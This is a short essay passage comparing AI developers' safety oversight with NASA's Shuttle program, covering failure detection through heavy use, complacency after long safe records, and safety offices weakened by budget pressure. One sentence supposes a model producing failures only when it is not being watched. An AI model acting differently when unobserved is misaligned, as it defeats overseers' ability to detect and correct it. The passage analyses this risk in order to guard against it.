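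AI developers have an advantage over rocket engineers because their systems are used far more often. The Shuttle flew 113 times in 22 years, while a popular model handles more requests than that in under a second. Common failures show up quickly, and a company can often correct them within days. Heavy use helps little with failures that are rare, or that a model produces only when it isn't being watched. A long record of harmless conversations could also reassure managers, as 24 successful launches did at NASA before the Challenger accident.

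AI programs also haven't yet faced the conditions that did the most damage at NASA, where Shuttle managers had to save money and still meet a launch date. The Shuttle's safety offices had looked adequate on an organisation chart for years, but they depended on the program, and that dependence mattered most once its managers were under this pressure. AI budgets are mostly growing, so a minister can pay for both chips and testers.
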